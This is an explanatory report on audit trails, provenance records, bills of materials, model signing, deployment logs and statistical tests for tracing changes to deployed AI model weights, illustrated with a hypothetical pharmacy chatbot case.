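# Audit trails and provenance records for changes to deployed model weights

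## How model weights change after release, and what a record of change is

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a design (its architecture) and a very large collection of learned numbers (its weights). After releasing a model, its developer usually keeps changing the weights, and so do other companies that build on it. They train the model further, correct particular facts, remove the influence of data they should not have used, or blend it with other models. An audit trail for model weights is a time-ordered log, protected against later alteration, of these changes and the deployments and approvals that went with them. Its main users are regulators and incident investigators, who have to work out why a model behaved as it did on a particular day, often months later, when the weights have changed again.

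### Weights, checkpoints and deployment

A neural network passes information through layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the strength of each connection a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples, and nobody chooses the final values one by one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the download for a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, at roughly 15 gigabytes.

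A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. A training run produces many checkpoints, and the developer picks one to release, either as a file that anyone can download or through an online service that keeps the file private. Deployment means using the model in a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An operator can therefore replace the checkpoint in a product without changing the product's name or appearance.

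Developers routinely replace the weights of released models. They fix problems that appear in use by fine-tuning the model again, which is far cheaper than training a new one. Where the weights are public, other people change them too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found large family trees of models that people had fine-tuned from other models. By July 2026 the site had 2.9 million model repositories, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. The site has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies the entries. An earlier survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models.

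### Ways of changing the weights

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for adapting an existing model. Many of them leave the weights unchanged. This report groups the techniques that produce new weights into seven kinds.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. The developer may supply examples of good answers, or may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Another form of fine-tuning, which takes less computation, trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The operator can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it permanently to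 the base model. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) writes the merged weights as W_merged = W_base + ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's contribution. A separate adapter needs the exact base checkpoint on which its developer trained it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that using it with any other version results in undefined behaviour. No standard tool checks that the adapter and checkpoint match.

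An edit is a direct, calculated change to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour, such as the name a model gives for a country's prime minister. It takes very little computing power, yet it can change behaviour substantially. A deletion, which researchers usually call unlearning, aims to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge. The developer, perhaps responding to a privacy request, starts from a "forget set", a list of the records or facts to remove.

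A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a new set, most simply by taking a weighted average of the corresponding numbers. It needs no training or new data, and the result has more than one parent model. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance with 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This rounding alters the numbers and can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact arithmetic, though many engineers treat quantisation as packaging. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the quantised copy commonly keeps the original's name.

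In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, sometimes on as few as 1,000 examples. Unlike the other kinds of change, distillation can pass on the teacher's behaviors, good and bad, without copying any of its weights. The teacher still belongs in the student's lineage, the chain of parent models and operations that led to a checkpoint.

After any of these operations, the old test results no longer strictly apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) makes this point about 4-bit models. Between release and retirement, such a checkpoint accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, each of which refers to one specific set of weights. A small modification may well leave the behaviour that matters unchanged, but someone has to test the new weights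 to find out.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

An operator can also change what users see without changing the weights, for example by editing the system prompt, filters or decoding settings. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message. Filters are separate programs that block or rewrite inputs and outputs. Decoding settings control how the software picks each next word from the probabilities the model calculates, and so how varied the answers are. The operator can also connect the model to a collection of documents it can draw on, or adjust the model's intermediate calculations while it runs, which is called activation steering.

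The effects can be as large as those of retraining. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months on one benchmark, with no public changelog. A customer could not tell from the answers alone whether new weights, a new prompt or a new setting had caused the drop.

An investigator can find a change to a system prompt by comparing last month's version with this month's. *SIA* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve both their own weights and the software around them, describes a change that this comparison would not reveal. After training on a legal benchmark with 191 criminal charges, a model became better at distinguishing between similar categories, such as different kinds of theft. The prompt gave no hint of this skill, which was only in the weights. An investigator who suspects a change in the weights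 still has to rule out a change in the configuration, which requires dated copies of both.

### Provenance records and audit trails

A provenance record lists the parent models, data, operation and settings used to make one set of weights, or checkpoint. An audit trail covers a period of time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can "reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it".

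A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, and in one month its staff do the following.

| Date | Event | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Engineers fine-tune a public base model on 40,000 past customer conversations, producing checkpoint A | A's record |
| 5 March | The chief pharmacist reviews tests of A and approves it; A goes live | none |
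| 12 March | An engineer merges A (70%) with a Spanish-language model from a public site (30%), producing checkpoint B | B's record |
| 14 March | The chief pharmacist reviews tests of B and approves it; B replaces A | none |
| 23 March | An engineer quantises B to 4 bits, producing checkpoint C | C's record |
| 24 March | C replaces B under B's approval, without new tests | none |
| 26 March | C turns out to crash on some servers; the night team puts A back | none |
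| 28 March | The engineers fix the servers; C returns | none |

The audit trail contains all eight rows, and the provenance records cover three of them. Suppose that on 27 March the assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of a children's painkiller, and the complaint reaches head office on 31 March. Staff there look up the live model, C, and find a faultless provenance record. From it they suspect the untested rounding and the Spanish model of unknown quality. Neither caused the error, because customers were talking to A on 27 March, and A contains neither. The more likely sources are the 40,000 conversations, the base model and the system prompt. Only the deployment entries show that A was live that day. But if they didn't link to A's provenance record, staff would know which model gave the answer and not how it was made.

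### The investigator's questions

Ojewale and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases of their own, a bank's mortgage assistant that recommends an unsuitable product and a hospital tool whose draft notes may omit follow-up care. In both, the reviewers first need basic facts that organisations today tend to scatter across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. For weights, the facts come down to six questions:

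- Which weights were live for this user at the time of the incident? Operators often release a new version to a fraction of users first, so two customers may meet different checkpoints in the same minute.
- What changed between those weights and the last version that behaved acceptably?
- When did someone make the change, and when did it reach users?
- From what inputs did the new weights come, meaning parent models, datasets, human feedback and forget sets?
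- Who approved the change, and under what conditions?
- What test results had that person seen, and on which checkpoint had the testers obtained them?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats the exact model and system version as necessary for reconstructing an incident, and recommends that developers and deployers keep a change log for each new version. But investigators often cannot establish the version themselves. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an incident in which the firm that deployed the system can collect its prompts, customer histories and serving logs, but not the model, which another company controls. The paper lists trustworthy proof of the model version as an open gap.

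People may also need to start from a bad input and find every model built from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing, where feasible, the models trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate the search for those models because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

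### Why the weights alone do not answer them

An investigator cannot, even in principle, answer four of the six questions by examining the weights instead of the paperwork. The numbers in a checkpoint contain no trace of when someone made it, which days it served customers, who approved it, or which tests the approver had read.

The questions of what changed, and from what inputs, are harder to dismiss, since the weights are the product of both. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a reader can infer from their contents, with trained weights, whose behaviour cannot be determined by inspection alone. Interpretability research, which tries to explain models from their internal workings, has not solved this problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious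 reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a model's mechanisms towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. That work includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, so partial methods already have a role in investigations.

The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most people assumed and that automated descriptions of when they fire can predict their behaviour. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Even if it does, these descriptions don't record how a neuron came to behave as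 it does.

Comparing checkpoints reveals more than examining one alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, identified which of two related checkpoints was the parent in 95.3% of decisions, using a third model from the same family as a reference. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can estimate the proportions of a merge. In the pharmacy case, it might well recover the 70/30 split if the Spanish model were among the candidates. If the list of candidates is incomplete, the estimated proportions don't match the actual merge. For models quantised to 4 bits or below, their tool cannot reliably distinguish rounding from a light fine-tune, and it cannot detect distillation at all.

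A comparison of this kind would not recover the 40,000 conversations. The engineers also cannot confirm how A was made by repeating the fine-tuning and checking that they get A again, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore regard the record made during training as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

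## Model cards, bills of materials and event logs

An investigator might look for answers to the six questions in a model card, a bill of materials or an event log. A model card describes a model for potential users. A bill of materials lists a system's components in a form that software can search. An event log records each time someone trains, tests, approves or deploys a model. Many developers already write model cards, and governments are encouraging bills of materials for AI. Event logs that also cover approvals are closer to a research proposal than an established practice.

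### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card describes a model's intended uses and limitations, including known biases, and usually summarises the training data, training settings and test results. On Hugging Face it is a mostly unstructured text file, according to CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the March 2026 manual for a widely used bill-of-materials format. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other software around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major releases.

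An investigator can learn from a card what the developer knew, or was willing to admit, at release. If the card for the pharmacy's checkpoint A had warned against questions about children's doses, the error of 27 March would look like a failure to act on a warning. Cards are much less useful for learning what happened after release. Ojewale and colleagues point out that staff often compile them by hand from internal notes and dashboards, and that each card typically describes the model at one release. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* adds that cards are poor at tracing a model's parents, that software cannot easily read them, and that developers have no consistent incentive to write them.

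Suppose the pharmacy keeps a single card for its assistant, which the staff write on 5 March to describe A and rewrite on 14 March to describe B. On 31 March, head office would read about B, which was not answering customers on the day of the error. If the staff had not rewritten the card, it would have described the right model, but only because the night team happened to put A back. A separate, dated card for every checkpoint would prevent this mix-up, though the engineers might not think a quantised copy like C needed one. Even a full set of cards would not show that A returned on 26 March.

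*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposes a structured record for each model, with a version number and links to the models upstream and downstream of it. Software would generate the readable model card from this record as a PDF or web page. A company that fine-tunes a public model would have less to write by hand, because most of the design comes from the parent model. The proposal is only a proof of concept, but its records are already close to a bill of materials.

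### The G7's minimum elements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies search their SBOMs for it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations set a practical standard for completeness in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). An SBOM should be complete enough that a company can conclude a flaw does not affect it if the flawed component is not listed. Similar lists for models and datasets would have made it possible to automate the search in the LAION-5B case.

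In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements, including 13 for models and 10 for datasets. The table below gives the elements that matter most when weights change, with entries the pharmacy might write for checkpoint C. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

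| Element | Content | Possible entry for C |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash value | Hash of the weights, the model file or related files | Hash of the 4-bit file |
| Model version | The producer's identifier for this version | 3.0 |
| Model timestamp | Time of the latest update, or the official release date | 23 March or 24 March |
| Model producer | Who made the model; can include those who pre-trained or fine-tuned it | The pharmacy chain and the developers of the base and Spanish models |
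| Model training properties | Techniques used, for example through a link to a model card | Link to a page about the fine-tuning |
| Model description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage | "Answers customers' questions. 4-bit copy of B, which merges A with a Spanish model." |
| Dataset hash | Hash of the dataset file | Hash of the 40,000 conversations |
| Dataset provenance | Origin, collection, processing and labelling | Chats from the chain's website, and how staff cleaned them |

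The model hash is the most useful entry because it ties the list to one exact file, provided the author makes clear which file that is. Authors without access to the file should enter "unknown", which is likely to be common among companies that use somebody else's model through an online service. The timestamp is less precise, since for C it could be the day the engineer made the checkpoint or the day it went live.

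The model description covers lineage along with capabilities and limitations, usually as free text, which software cannot search reliably. Authors can also record lineage with the document's "dependency relationship" element, which mainly shows that one component includes another but can also show that one is "largely derived" from another. This works well for a fine-tuned or quantised model but is awkward for a merge. B takes 30% of its mix from the Spanish model, for example, and the agencies do not explain whether that counts as "largely". The proportions would have to go into the free text.

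None of the 50 elements records who approved a model or why someone changed it. One element holds the signature of the SBOM's author, but that person may only have compiled the list and had no say in the release. The gap exists because the agencies want companies to find and fix vulnerable components, and for that it hardly matters who approved them. The elements are also voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI, presents them as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect from such a list, and the working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation.

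Bills of materials also reveal more about changes when people write them more often. CISA and its partners want a new SBOM for each version or update, and a revised one when the author finds a mistake. They also want authors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld, since an investigator would treat the two very differently. If the pharmacy followed this advice, it would have separate lists for A, B and C, and staff could compare them. But the night team's return to A would not produce a new list, because A was not a new version.

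The general guidance has two other weaknesses for AI. It lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, and an author who reads this literally could leave out the weights, so the additional AI elements matter. CISA also acknowledges that cloud services change so often that a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both the company sending it and the one receiving it.

### Ancestry in SPDX and CycloneDX

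The G7 agencies list what to record and leave the file format to others. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two formats in wide use. Both can record a model's parentage more precisely than a free-text description can.

An SPDX author writes short statements that each link one item to another. *RelationshipType* defines the permitted links, including "ancestorOf", "descendantOf", "modifiedBy", "trainedOn" and "testedOn". The pharmacy could write that A is ancestorOf B, that the Spanish model is ancestorOf B, that B is ancestorOf C, and that A is trainedOn the customer conversations. A program can follow these statements backwards from C to the conversations, or forwards from a faulty dataset to every model that depends on it.

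The SPDX link type "AncestorOf" does not show whether engineers fine-tuned the parent model, merged it or rounded its weights. The record's author can add this by describing the operation as a "build", listing the inputs, outputs and tools, and the person or program that started it. Version 3.0.1 has no link type for approval. Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the SPDX group responsible for AI and datasets, writes in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the release candidate for version 3.1 raises the number of link types from 59 to 76.

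In CycloneDX, a model's entry has a "pedigree" section that lists its ancestors, each of which can have its own pedigree. CycloneDX's guide tells developers to record changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation, adapters, conversion between file formats, and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Its examples don't include merges, edits or deletions, although a pedigree can list several parents. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* also defines a property for the tuning method, with standard values for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and several kinds of adapter, but none for edits, merges or deletions.

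Small mistakes can make such records hard to use. CycloneDX's own examples contain some, and although these examples are simplified, engineers tend to copy examples. The taxonomy defines the property as "tune_method", but its sample record uses "tuning_method", so a search for one name would miss every record with the other. In the guide's example of a model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama, the parent has a name and a package address but no version. If Meta replaced the files under that name, nobody could tell which ones the child came from. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* has a better example, in which the record for a fictional speech model includes the parent's version number and links to its records, but the training dataset has no hash.

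Unlike the G7 elements, CycloneDX has fields for the reason behind a change. For ordinary software, its *Pedigree* record includes the author and date of a change, a message about it, and the defect or request it resolves. A developer could fill in the same fields for a model. The record can also hold a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, but this would be of little use for a model's billions of weights. In version 2.0, scheduled for autumn 2026, each finding comes with its evidence, its date and the name of whoever made it, so a supplier and an independent auditor could record conflicting conclusions in one file.

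### Attestations of how the weights were made

A developer can claim any ancestry for a model in a bill of materials. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) describe a wider gap in the language model supply chain, where developers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the files in question. An attestation, a signed statement about how something was produced, can close part of this gap. The open framework in-toto gives attestations a common structure, with a "subject" (the file and its hash) and a "predicate" (the claim about that file).

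SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for how a build system produced a piece of software. Google (2023) proposed extending it to model training. For the pharmacy's merge, such an attestation could contain:

- the hash of B, as the subject;
- the type of operation, a weighted average of two models;
- the settings, 70% and 30%;
- the hashes of A and the Spanish model, as dependencies;
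- the identity of the computing platform that ran the merge;
- the start and finish times on 12 March;
- references to logs that might help in a later investigation.

The platform produces this statement as it runs the job, so the investigator has to trust the platform and the people who run it, but does not have to rely on an engineer's memory or honesty. The statement may be incomplete. Even at Build Level 3, where SLSA requires a full account of the settings users control, the list of dependencies is only "best effort", so a platform could omit a parent model or dataset and still comply. The start and finish times are optional.

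A valid signature shows who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves readers to decide whose claims to trust, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. Signatures are useful to an investigator mainly because they identify who made a false claim.

SLSA's build predicate has no standard field for approval, but a developer can sign a separate attestation for it. An example from SLSA (2023) records that some code passed human review, with the time and a link to the review. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added the *Source* track, a set of rules for managing source code. At its highest level, two trusted people must review every change to protected code. That requirement would cover the pharmacy's training scripts but not checkpoint A, which the scripts produced and which no reviewer can read line by line.

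### The event log of Ojewale and colleagues

In the log that Ojewale and colleagues propose, software writes the technical entries automatically. Their types include the start of fine-tuning, a saved checkpoint, an evaluation, a completed deployment, a change in which users receive a version, a change of settings, and the opening or closing of an incident. People write the decisions, which have three types of their own:

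- An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model.
- A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal controls, within a stated time or scope.
- An attestation, in this scheme, is a person's statement on a matter such as licensing or whether the tests were complete.

Every decision entry includes the person responsible, the reason, the models or deployments it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as test reports. All entries share twelve core fields: an event number, time, system, actor and event type; identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment; a free-form field for details; two hashes that link the entry to the previous one, so that later alterations can be detected; and an optional signature.

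In the pharmacy case, head office could find the live checkpoint by filtering the log for the assistant's deployments, and would also see that C was deployed without new tests. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses could require an approval that covers the model before any deployment. Under that rule, B's approval would not have covered C unless the chief pharmacist had explicitly extended it. Someone would have had to test C or sign a waiver giving a reason.

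The scheme is weaker on lineage. Its core fields include one model identifier and no field for a parent, so B's two parents would go into the free-form details, much as they would in the G7's model description. Ojewale and colleagues name no event type for an edit, a merge or a deletion. Their software records events automatically by attaching to the Hugging Face program that trains models, and an engineer who merges two files never runs that program. Unless the engineer added a logging command to the merge script, the log would go straight from A to the deployment of B.

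Ojewale and colleagues present their software, a small Python library, as a proof of concept that implements only part of the design. They apply the design only to the hypothetical bank and hospital cases, and call for studies of how auditors and regulators use such logs. They also warn that a busy system can generate millions of entries, and that the order of events does not prove that one caused another. In the pharmacy case, staff could use the log to identify A and its training data, but they would still have to find out why A gave the wrong dose.

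The records are more useful together. If each log entry includes the checkpoint's hash, an investigator can trace a deployment to the matching bill of materials, and from there to the model card and the build attestation. The table below compares what each type of record can provide if its authors fill it in fully and honestly.

| Investigator's question | Model or system card | Bill of materials, with build attestations | Event log |
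|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights were live for this user? | No | No, though its hash can confirm the identity of a file | Yes, if deployment entries identify the checkpoint and user group |
| What changed since the last acceptable version? | Only roughly, by comparing two cards | Parents and tuning method; attestations add the operation and settings | Yes for logged fine-tuning; merges and edits need manual entries |
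| When did someone make the change, and when did it reach users? | Release date at most | Time of the latest update; attestations can add when the job ran | Yes, both |
| From what inputs did the new weights come? | A summary of the training data | Yes, with hashes, though the list may be incomplete | Datasets; parent models only in free-form details |
| Who approved it, and under what conditions? | Not normally | Only through a separate review attestation | Yes, including waivers and reasons |
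| What test results had the approver seen, and for which checkpoint? | Published results, but not what the approver read | Some results, but not what the approver read | Yes, if the approval refers to the test report and the report identifies the checkpoint |

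## Identifying the exact weights and which version was live

A hash can tie a deployment entry, a bill of materials and a test report to the same weights, which a name cannot do reliably. Because a large model consists of many files, an operator needs one hash that covers all of them. The operator also needs a log that links this hash to conversations, because the hash alone does not show which customers were using those weights on a given day.

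### Hashing and signing a model

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB. A model also needs small files that affect its answers, such as a configuration file describing the architecture and a tokenizer, which splits text into units called tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from two versions into a model that nobody had released, and every signature would still be valid.

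The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers the whole set with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The procedure has five steps:

1. The signing program calculates a hash of each file, usually with SHA-256, a standard algorithm whose result is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file.
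2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into a small separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. Anyone who later receives the model runs a program that recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

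Red Hat's engineers signed a small IBM model and then deleted its configuration file. Verification failed, even though they had not touched the weights. The signing program can also combine the file hashes into a single root hash, which changes if any file changes. The root hash is the most convenient value to log.

A developer can sign with a long-lived key or a company certificate, but someone must guard the key. Alternatively, the developer can log in to Sigstore, a public signing service, with an existing account and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service also records each signature in a transparency log that outsiders can check, so a rogue insider cannot quietly release a model in the company's name.

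NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less advanced. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account.

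A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the files have not changed since they were signed. In the Kaggle design, the signer is whoever uploaded the model, who may not have trained it. The signature does not show how the weights were made or from what data. If an intruder alters the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will still be valid, which is why Google adds the condition that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The build attestations described earlier can supply the missing history, but developers have not settled how to tie them to the signature. On GitHub, ralphbean asks whether the signature should also cover the hashes of the other attestations.

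A signature also does not expire when a better model becomes available. The pharmacy's checkpoint A would have passed verification on 27 March, just as it did on 5 March.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature at upload, at deployment and whenever someone uses the model as an input to another. The check at deployment is the most useful to an investigator, because the server can verify the files as it loads them and write the root hash to the log. That entry is more reliable than one typed by an engineer, who may record the version they meant to deploy rather than the one the server loaded.

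### How quantisation and conversion break the match

Two checkpoints that differ in a single bit have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models, so hashes can't show how similar two checkpoints are. The table shows how the pharmacy's manifest changes when the engineer quantises B to make C. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| File | B (16-bit) | C (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|
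| Configuration | 41d0 | 9be2 |
| Tokenizer | c77a | c77a |
| Weights, part 1 | 08f3 | 5a16 |
| Weights, part 2 | e92b | no such file |
| Root hash | 3f6c | d18e |

Only the tokenizer still matches. The configuration differs because it includes the precision of the weights, and the smaller weights now fit in one file. Converting a model to another file format or splitting its weights into smaller files would also change its hashes, even if every weight kept the same value. An investigator who finds d18e in the deployment log and 3f6c in the test report cannot tell from the hashes that one model was made from the other.

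A signed entry made at the time of conversion restores the link. It must include the root hashes of both parent and child, the name and version of the conversion program, its settings, any sample data it used to choose the rounding, and the identity of the person or machine that ran it. An investigator can then trace C to B, and use B's own record to trace it to A and the Spanish model. If the entry is missing, she has to rely on lineage tests, which compare the weights themselves and can give only a probable answer.

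She can also check the entry. If the rounding program gives the same output every time, anyone who has B can run the program on it again and compare the root hash of the result with C's. Fine-tuning can't be checked this way because it isn't repeatable.

C would still need its own tests. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) plan to evaluate every quantised checkpoint again as a separate model. If a change involves two operations, the record should show both. Releasebot's *Together AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes a service that merges an adapter into a base model and then quantises the result before deployment. An investigator who suspects that quantisation caused a problem would also want the root hash of the merged model from before that step, if the service keeps it.

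Software can also replace weights without anyone asking it to. In October 2026 Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it ran an automatic compatibility update and switched to new weight files. The first responses therefore came from the old files and the rest from the new ones. Because their software had saved the hashes only at the start of the run, their original report gave the old hashes for all the responses. They now check the hashes after each part of an experiment, and plan to check them before and after every response and exclude any response where the hashes differ.

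### Version names and the deployment log

Customers of an online model service never see the weight files, so their own records usually identify a model by name, and the provider can redirect that name to a different model. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, answers requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters (weights). Together AI's published rules exclude automatic redirects when, for example, the new model behaves very differently or costs over 10% more. In those cases, both models are available for two weeks, and customers have to switch themselves.

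Published notices help to date such changes, but planned dates can move. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) announced that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to Kimi K2.6 from 30 May. Cloudflare had earlier given 10 May as the date for retiring K2.5, so an investigator with only the earlier notice could misdate the switch by 20 days. Model names can also be incomplete. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes its version of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 4-bit model, but the name that customers' programs use does not include the precision.

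The operator's deployment log should link each name to a root hash and record exactly when that link changed. It must also cover staged rollouts, in which the operator increases a new checkpoint's share of users in steps, and rollbacks to the old checkpoint. Each rollback needs its own entry, because if an engineer restores the previous entry instead, the log will no longer show when customers used the faulty checkpoint.

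Suppose the pharmacy brings C back in stages on 28 March. Its software has assigned every account to one of 100 groups, numbered 0 to 99, and each conversation stays on the checkpoint it started with.

| Time | Deployment entry |
|---|---|
| 26 March, 02:10 | All groups return to A |
| 28 March, 09:00 | New conversations from groups 0–9 go to C |
| 28 March, 10:40 | New conversations from groups 0–49 go to C |
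| 28 March, 15:00 | New conversations from all groups go to C |

A customer complains that at 10:42 on 28 March the assistant recommended two cold remedies that should not be taken together. Head office looks up the request and finds that the account belongs to group 37. The conversation began at 10:31, when group 37 was still on A, so A gave the answer, even though the software was sending the group's new conversations to C by 10:42. The server's own entry confirms this, because the server loaded A's files on 26 March and the log contains their root hash. The request used version 14 of the system prompt and no adapter.

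Adapters make it harder to identify which weights produced an answer. An operator can keep one base model on a server and load a different adapter for each business customer, so two people using the same server at the same time may get answers from different weights. The log then needs two hashes for each request, one for the base model and one for the adapter. If the operator permanently merges the adapter into the base model, the result is a new checkpoint with one root hash.

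Much of this work becomes unnecessary if the software saves the hashes with every response. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a service with a million responses a day would need about 32 MB a day for the root hashes, before compression. The rollout entries remain useful as a check, because a response whose hash conflicts with them points to a routing fault.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

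Customers and regulators who lack access to the deployment log or doubt it can still send the same questions to the service at different times and test whether the answers come from the same model. A model's wording normally varies from one answer to the next, so the tests compare many answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a service's answers with answers from the published weights. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let S be the average count for pairs of answers from the service, R the average for pairs from the reference model, and M the average for pairs with one answer from each. The test calculates

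D = S + R − 2M.

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The auditor works out how large D would get by chance and raises an alarm if the observed value is in the top 5% of those chance values. In 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, using a stricter 1% level for each comparison. It also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from its answers to prompts about Wikipedia articles, so a change can be visible in answers on subjects unrelated to the new training data.

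Later tests need fewer answers or detect smaller changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, all ranks should be equally common. The prompts resemble ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send the genuine model's answers.

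Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that some services return with the text to check whether a model has changed. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities of the candidate tokens with those from earlier requests. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

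Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect weight changes from the tokens a model returns. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely, with the temperature, the setting for randomness, at its minimum. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. An unchanged model can also repeat a token by chance. If the two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all match in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of cases, so the researchers use five such prompts and, in live monitoring, count only shifts that last at least four days.

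A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for an overall shift, which a different temperature or system prompt could cause, and then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

The table compares the tests. Power is the share of real changes that a test detects. AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

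| Test | What the auditor needs | Error rates and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | About 10 answers per prompt, and reference answers | Median power 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, with 5% false alarms; under $1 per audit |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | One answer per prompt, and a local copy of the model | 5% false alarms; higher power than the 2024 test for the same number of requests |
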